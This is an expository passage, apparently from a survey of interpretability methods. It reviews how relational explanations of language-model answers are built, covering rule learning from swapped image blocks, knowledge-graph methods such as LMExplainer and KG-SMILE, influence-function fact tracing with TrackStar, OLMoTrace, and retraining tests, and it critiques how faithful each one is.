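Replacing Texas with California inside a model can show that the state affects the answer, but the researcher still has to supply the relation between Dallas and Texas. Other researchers have taken relations from rules learned by a logic program, databases of facts, and the documents a model trained on. An explanation built from these sources can state a relation such as "located in", which a set of token scores can't, but the model may not have used that relation.

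### Learning rules from swapped blocks

Suppose an image classifier recognises pictures in which a green block sits on a blue one. LIME would highlight both blocks, but it would also do so if the classifier only needed a green block and a blue block anywhere in the picture.

*Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts* (Rabold, Deininger and colleagues, 2019) combines LIME with Aleph, a program that learns logical rules from examples, to tell these cases apart. Aleph needs positive examples, negative examples and a list of facts about each one, such as "block 1 is green" and "block 1 is left of block 2". It picks a positive example, builds the most specific rule that covers it, then looks for a more general rule that covers many positive examples and few negative ones. It repeats this until its rules cover all the positive examples.

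The combined method works as follows:

1. LIME divides the image into a grid and finds the few patches that matter most to the classifier.
2. The program records each patch's colour and the spatial relations between patches. It chooses from a fixed list: left of, right of, above, below, directly on and directly under.
3. For each relation, it swaps the two patches and works out which relations hold in the new image.
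4. The classifier rates the new image, which counts as a positive example if its probability reaches 0.8 and as a negative one otherwise.
5. Aleph learns a rule from all the examples.

Ordinary LIME blanks out patches of an image. Swapping two blocks keeps both in the image and changes only their positions, so if the classifier's probability drops, the arrangement must matter.

Rabold and colleagues tested the method on artificial images of coloured squares. They trained a network to recognise images with a green square to the left of a blue one, and it reached 93.5% accuracy. For one image, the swaps produced three positive and four negative examples. From these, Aleph derived the rule that a green square is left of a blue square, which classified all seven correctly.

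The second concept was a tower with a blue square at the base and a green and a cyan square above it in either order. The network was 98.7% accurate, but the rules were less successful. With three patches, Aleph's rule required only that the cyan square sit directly on something, and it was right for 9 of 11 examples. With four patches, the rule was that a cyan square is above a blue one. Both rules hold for every tower but also for many arrangements that aren't towers, and Rabold and colleagues acknowledge that they are too general.

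A single swap can also change several relations. If the green square is both left of and above the blue one, swapping them reverses both relations. Swapping one of the squares with a patch of background can help because it may change only one relation.

The method identifies which visible arrangement the classifier responds to. For this purpose, the swap itself tests whether the classifier uses the relation.

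### Applying the method to text

Some sentences allow a similar swap, such as changing "The dog bit the man" to "The man bit the dog", which keeps the same words but changes the relation between them. A text version of the method would need a program that extracts such relations and swaps words without breaking the grammar. But swapping "Dallas" and "capital" in the running example gives "The Dallas of the state containing capital is", which isn't a useful test.

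For an unstated relation, an investigator could replace "Dallas" with other cities and take facts about each city from a database. Aleph would then look for a rule that predicts when the model answers "Austin". The results might look like this:

| City in the prompt | Model answers "Austin" | In Texas | West of the Mississippi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Houston | Yes | Yes | Yes |
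| Chicago | No | No | No |
| Atlanta | No | No | No |
| Denver | No | No | Yes |

The first four cities fit "in Texas" and "west of the Mississippi" equally well, and only Denver rules out the second. So the investigator has to choose the cities carefully, and the database has to contain the right relation.

A rule such as "the model answers 'Austin' when the city is in Texas" would state the relation. But like other results from replacing city names, it would show only a pattern in the answers, not how the model gets them. In the block images, a swap changes a relation but not the objects. Replacing Dallas with Denver also changes the object, so it isn't equivalent to keeping Dallas and changing its location. Rabold and colleagues worked only with images, and nobody appears to have tried their method on unstated relations in text.

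### Attaching a knowledge graph to a model

A knowledge graph is a database of subject–relation–object triples. ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge, has about 800,000 concepts and 2.5 million links, so it might supply the common-sense rules that questions leave out.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *LMExplainer*, used ConceptNet to explain answers to multiple-choice questions. Their system has five steps:

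1. It looks up the words of the question and the options in ConceptNet, and collects concepts up to two links away.
2. The language model scores each concept's relevance to the question, and the system keeps the top 200.
3. A graph attention network, a small neural network that passes information along the links, updates each concept using its neighbours.
4. Another small network combines the results with the language model's own representation of the question to choose an answer.
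5. A GPT model receives the answer and the concepts with the most attention. It writes one explanation of why the system chose that answer and another of why it rejected the others.

The attention in step 3 determines how much concept $i$ draws on its neighbour $j$:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(a_{ij})}{\sum_{l}\exp(a_{il})}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is a raw score that the network learns to compute, and $l$ runs over all the neighbours of $i$. If a concept has two neighbours with raw scores of 2 and 0, their attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12.

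Because of step 4, LMExplainer explains a combined system and not the original language model. RoBERTa-large alone answered 70.2% of the CommonsenseQA test questions correctly and the combined system answered 77.3%, so their answers must have differed on at least 7% of the questions. With the stronger Llama-2-7B, accuracy was 78.2% without the graph and 77.4% with it. The graph may have had little effect on that system's answers, even though every explanation drew on it.

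One question asks what someone is doing if they are sitting quietly with their eyes moving. The system correctly chose "reading", and its top five concepts were "quiet chattering mind", "not making sound", "mind focuses", "glasses for people with poor eyesight" and "war". Step 3 uses ConceptNet's link types, but this list contains only concepts. The GPT model then has to infer how each concept relates to the answer.

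A written explanation can link a concept to an answer even when the two have no sensible relation. For a question about what parents tell a child to do at the weekend, the system wrongly chose "clean room", and one of its top concepts was "Subway". The GPT model's written explanation was that a subway might stand for daily routines, and hence for regular tasks such as cleaning a room. Nothing in the ranking supports this interpretation.

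Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 rate explanations for 20 questions on faithfulness and three other qualities. Explanations of correct answers scored far higher than explanations of wrong ones. However, GPT-4's instructions equated the lowest rating with a model that is always wrong and the highest with one that is always right. The ratings therefore probably reflect whether the answer was correct, even though a faithful explanation of a wrong answer should also score well. Experts rated the explanations' overall quality at 0.91 out of 1 and 50 members of the public rated it at 0.85, but these ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

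A follow-up paper, *XplainLLM* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), collected 24,204 such explanations for RoBERTa-large and Llama-3-8B. The researchers then put explanations of similar questions into the prompts of other models, including GPT-4. On 20 questions, the average rating of GPT-4's explanations rose from 0.71 to 0.79, while the average for GPT-3.5 stayed at 0.67. GPT-4 can learn from the examples how to write a well-organised explanation, but it has no graph network attached, so an explanation in this style is not a record of how it chose its answer.

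LMExplainer can show which everyday concepts the combined system attended to. To show that a relation on the graph affected an answer, a researcher could delete that one link, run the system again and compare the effect with that of deleting a random link. Chen and colleagues instead removed whole components. Without the component that interprets the graph, RoBERTa-large's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 72.0%. This drop shows that the component is useful overall, but it doesn't show that any particular link affected any particular answer.

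### Scoring facts placed in the prompt

Some systems look up triples in a knowledge graph and give them to the language model along with the question. For the Dallas question, the prompt might then include (Dallas, located in, Texas) and (Texas, capital, Austin). The missing relation becomes context knowledge, and an attribution method can give it a score.

Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Knowledge Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation (KG-RAG) with KG-SMILE*, did this for medical facts. KG-SMILE is essentially LIME with triples in place of words:

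1. Ask the question with the full graph and keep the answer.
2. Make 20 copies of the graph with random triples missing, and ask the question again with each copy.
3. Measure how similar each new answer is to the original by comparing numerical representations of their meaning.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts this similarity from the missing triples, with more or less weight on each copy depending on how similar its graph is to the original.

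The coefficients show which parts of the graph had the most influence. The researchers tested the method on ten questions about diabetes with GPT-3.5-turbo. For each question, they marked the parts of the graph that ought to matter and measured how well the coefficients identified them. The average AUC was 0.878 when the model always chose its most likely next word, and 0.744 when it sampled words from its predicted probabilities. Results varied between questions. For one about molecular interactions in a form of diabetes that affects newborns, the AUCs were 0.50 and 0.10, respectively.

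The marks record what should matter to a good answer, which may differ from what influenced GPT-3.5's answer. Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues also report a separate measure of "faithfulness", the correlation between these AUCs and GPT-3.5's accuracy on outside benchmarks, but this doesn't test whether a fact influenced an answer. The paper gives two conflicting values for the correlation without random sampling (0.933 and 0.976) and two with it (0.070 and 0.846).

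The linear model fits almost perfectly, with squared errors of around $10^{-31}$, but a linear model with at least 20 coefficients can fit 20 results exactly and still predict the results of other removals poorly. A better test would be to remove new sets of triples and check whether the scores predict the new answers, as the linear datamodeling score does for passages.

A stability test added one new triple at a time to the graph. Without random sampling, the explanation stayed the same in nine of ten cases. In the tenth, the overlap between the old and new explanations fell to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The added triple linked a biological process to type 1 diabetes, and one of the ten questions asks what that process is associated with. A large change may have been appropriate because the new triple answers that question.

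KG-SMILE does test whether the answer depends on particular facts in the prompt, which the LMExplainer study did not do. Removing a whole triple is still a blunt test of a relation, because the two names disappear along with it. The Dallas example suggests more precise changes:

| Change to the facts in the prompt | What a changed answer would suggest |
|---|---|
| Remove (Dallas, located in, Texas) | The answer depends on something in this triple |
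| Change it to (Dallas, outside, Texas) | The relation matters, since both names are still there |
| Change it to (Dallas, located in, Kansas) and add (Kansas, capital, Topeka) | If the answer is "Topeka", the model follows the stated location |

KG-SMILE's scores come from removals like the one in the first row. Such scores can also be low for facts the model already knows.

Even a perfect version of this method would explain only how a model answers when it has the graph, but the original question was how it answers without one.

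### Tracing an answer to training documents

A model's background knowledge comes from its training data, so another approach is to look for the documents from which it learned a fact. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) named this task fact tracing in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*.

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate how the model's answer would change if one document had counted slightly more during training. The calculation uses the model's loss, which is lower when the model gives a text a higher probability.

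1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the answer, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the model's weights.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on the training document.
3. Adjust for the way the effects of different weights depend on one another.
4. Multiply the two gradients together weight by weight, and add up the results.

In symbols, the influence of document $z$ on question and answer $q$ is

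$$I(z,q) = -\nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

where $L$ is the loss and $H$ is the matrix that describes the dependence in step 3. A negative value means that giving the document more weight would lower the loss on the answer. For a model with 8 billion weights, $H$ has $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so practical methods approximate it or leave it out. TracIn, a method from 2020, leaves it out and adds up the products of the gradients at several points during training. It also drops the minus sign, so a positive score means that the document helps.

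Suppose, in an invented example, that a model has only two weights and the gradient for the answer is (3, 1).

| Document | Gradient | Product with (3, 1) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the fact | (2, 0) | 6 | 0.95 |
| Contradicts the fact | (−1, 2) | −1 | −0.14 |
| Long and unrelated | (20, −50) | 10 | 0.06 |

With a learning rate of 0.01, one training step on the first document would lower the loss on the answer by about 0.06. The long document has a higher dot product only because its gradient is large. Cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, ranks the document that states the fact highest.

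This calculation fails if the model has already learned a document so well that its loss on that document is near zero. The gradient is then near zero too, even if the model learned the fact from that document earlier in training. Akyürek and colleagues call this problem saturation. Similarly, passages in a prompt get low scores when the model has already learned their contents.

To create cases with known sources, Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned mT5, a small multilingual model from Google, on sentences labelled with the facts they express. They studied facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. Each method ranked the true sources for a fact together with up to 300 other sentences. They scored each method by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the first true source, so a method that always ranked a true source first would score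 1.

The best attribution method scored 0.68. BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight, scored 0.78 without any access to the model. The attribution method TracIn outscored BM25, 1.00 to 0.88, on invented facts about numbered entities, for which the researchers varied the wording to make word matching harder.

Akyürek and colleagues also point out that a model could learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence saying that he was born in Honolulu. Their labels for real facts mostly leave out such indirect sources. A model might similarly learn which state Dallas is in from addresses, sports reports and weather forecasts, without reading the sentence "Dallas is in Texas".

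### How often influential documents state the fact

In the early tests, methods had to search only a short list of candidates. *TRAK* (2023) applied a faster gradient method to the same benchmark. But in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) found that TRAK's mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.401 with 300 distractors to 0.001 when it had to search 19.6 million sentences.

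Chang and colleagues developed TrackStar, a method that uses cosine similarity and reduces the weight of gradient patterns common to all the questions. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and searched all of it for documents that influenced the model's answers about 5,415 facts. They tested the documents in two ways. They had another language model judge whether a document stated the fact, and they gave the trained model one more training step on a document and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

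| Method | Mean reciprocal rank of the first passage that states the fact | Average rise in probability from the top ten passages |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 0.83 percentage points |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 2.11 percentage points |

BM25 was better at finding passages that state a fact, but the passages TrackStar found had more effect on the model's answer. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, those labelled as stating the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52 points, while those TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90 points.

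For 51.5% of the facts, at least one of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact. Among facts whose two entities appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of the top ten passages stated the fact, and about another 40% contained at least part of one of the entities' names. These shares are approximate because the judging model had error rates of 11% to 13% in a manual check.

The model seems to learn a general pattern from some influential passages. For a question about the country where the Munich Symphony Orchestra originated, the top passage was a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. Other passages support the answer only with a further inference. For a question about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. A reader has to add that people from Amsterdam usually speak Dutch, so even the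 training document does not state the relation.

The extra training step is a limited test because it shows how a passage would affect the finished model, not how it affected the model during its original training. If the model learned a fact long ago, training it on another sentence stating that fact may have little effect. The test also favours TrackStar, because the effect of a small training step depends on the same gradients that TrackStar uses to choose passages.

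For 1,592 questions that the model answered incorrectly, only 7.1% of the top passages supported its answer. Many of these answers were acceptable alternatives, such as "actor" for Ricky Gervais where the dataset expected "comedian". The low figure suggests that wrong answers often came from guesses based on partial matches rather than from false statements in documents.

Chang and colleagues found that influential passages were more likely to contain the fact for larger models and after more training. That trend might continue in current models. More recently, in *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained small GPT-2-type models on controlled datasets and tested three influence methods, including TrackStar. The top examples were relevant to the model's output on average, but they still did not always contain the fact or grammatical feature being tested.

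Other recent studies use invented facts so that the researchers know where a model learned them. *DataDignity* (2026) continued training existing models on invented encyclopedia articles, without the test questions or their answers. Attribution methods then had to rank the articles most likely to support each response. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) also uses invented facts, and finds that repeated information and distracting text make sources harder to identify. It therefore scores each token of a document separately and adds up only the highest scores. This may help locate the relevant sentence in a long document, but a fact like the location of Dallas will still have many sources.

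### Matching the words of an answer

Gradient methods require too much computation for the largest training sets. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) takes a much simpler approach. It searches for the exact words of a model's response in the 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) used to train OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

1. Find the longest stretches of the response that appear word for word in the training data.
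2. Keep the most distinctive ones, meaning those whose words are rare or that contain many words. The number kept is 5% of the number of tokens in the response.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch, chosen at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. Use BM25 to rank the documents by how many words they share with the prompt and response.

The system is fast because its index lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so it can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. For responses averaging 458 tokens, the search took 4.46 seconds. GPT-4o gave the first document an average relevance rating of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

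In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. OLMoTrace found the same words in the training data and linked to the web page they came from, so a user could check the claim in context.

OLMoTrace would be less useful for the Dallas prompt. If the response were just "Austin", it would retrieve ten random documents from the huge number that contain the word, and these might be about music festivals or people called Austin. If the model wrote "Dallas is in Texas" first, the matches would probably be better, but they would be for a sentence the model may not have needed.

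OLMoTrace shows where the words of a response appear in the training data. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the response or as evidence that the response is true. A match alone is therefore neither contributive nor corroborative attribution, though a reader can use the matching document to look for corroboration.

### Retraining without the fact

The most direct way to test whether training documents caused an answer is to change them and retrain the model. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a procedure that finds the documents relevant to a group of questions, replaces them, retrains the model, and measures its accuracy on those questions. Removing relevant documents suppressed learning, and adding more raised accuracy.

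Replacing documents chosen by BM25 generally had more effect than replacing the same number chosen by DPR, a search method that compares meaning. This qualifies Chang and colleagues' results. One more passage stating a fact may add little to a finished model, but removing many such passages before training can prevent the model from learning the fact.

To test whether a model uses the location of Dallas to answer the question about the capital, researchers could change every document that places Dallas in Texas to place it in Kansas, while leaving any direct links between Dallas and Austin unchanged. After retraining, a model that uses the location should answer "Topeka", while a model that relies on the direct links should still answer "Austin".

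Nobody appears to have run this test on a bridge fact. Akyürek and colleagues and Chang and colleagues asked their models for the traced facts directly, not for answers that depend on those facts as an intermediate step. The test would also be hard to do cleanly, because a single missed address ending in "Dallas, TX" could teach the model the original location. The retrained model might also learn a different way to reach the answer, in which case the result would describe the new model and not the one that first answered "Austin".
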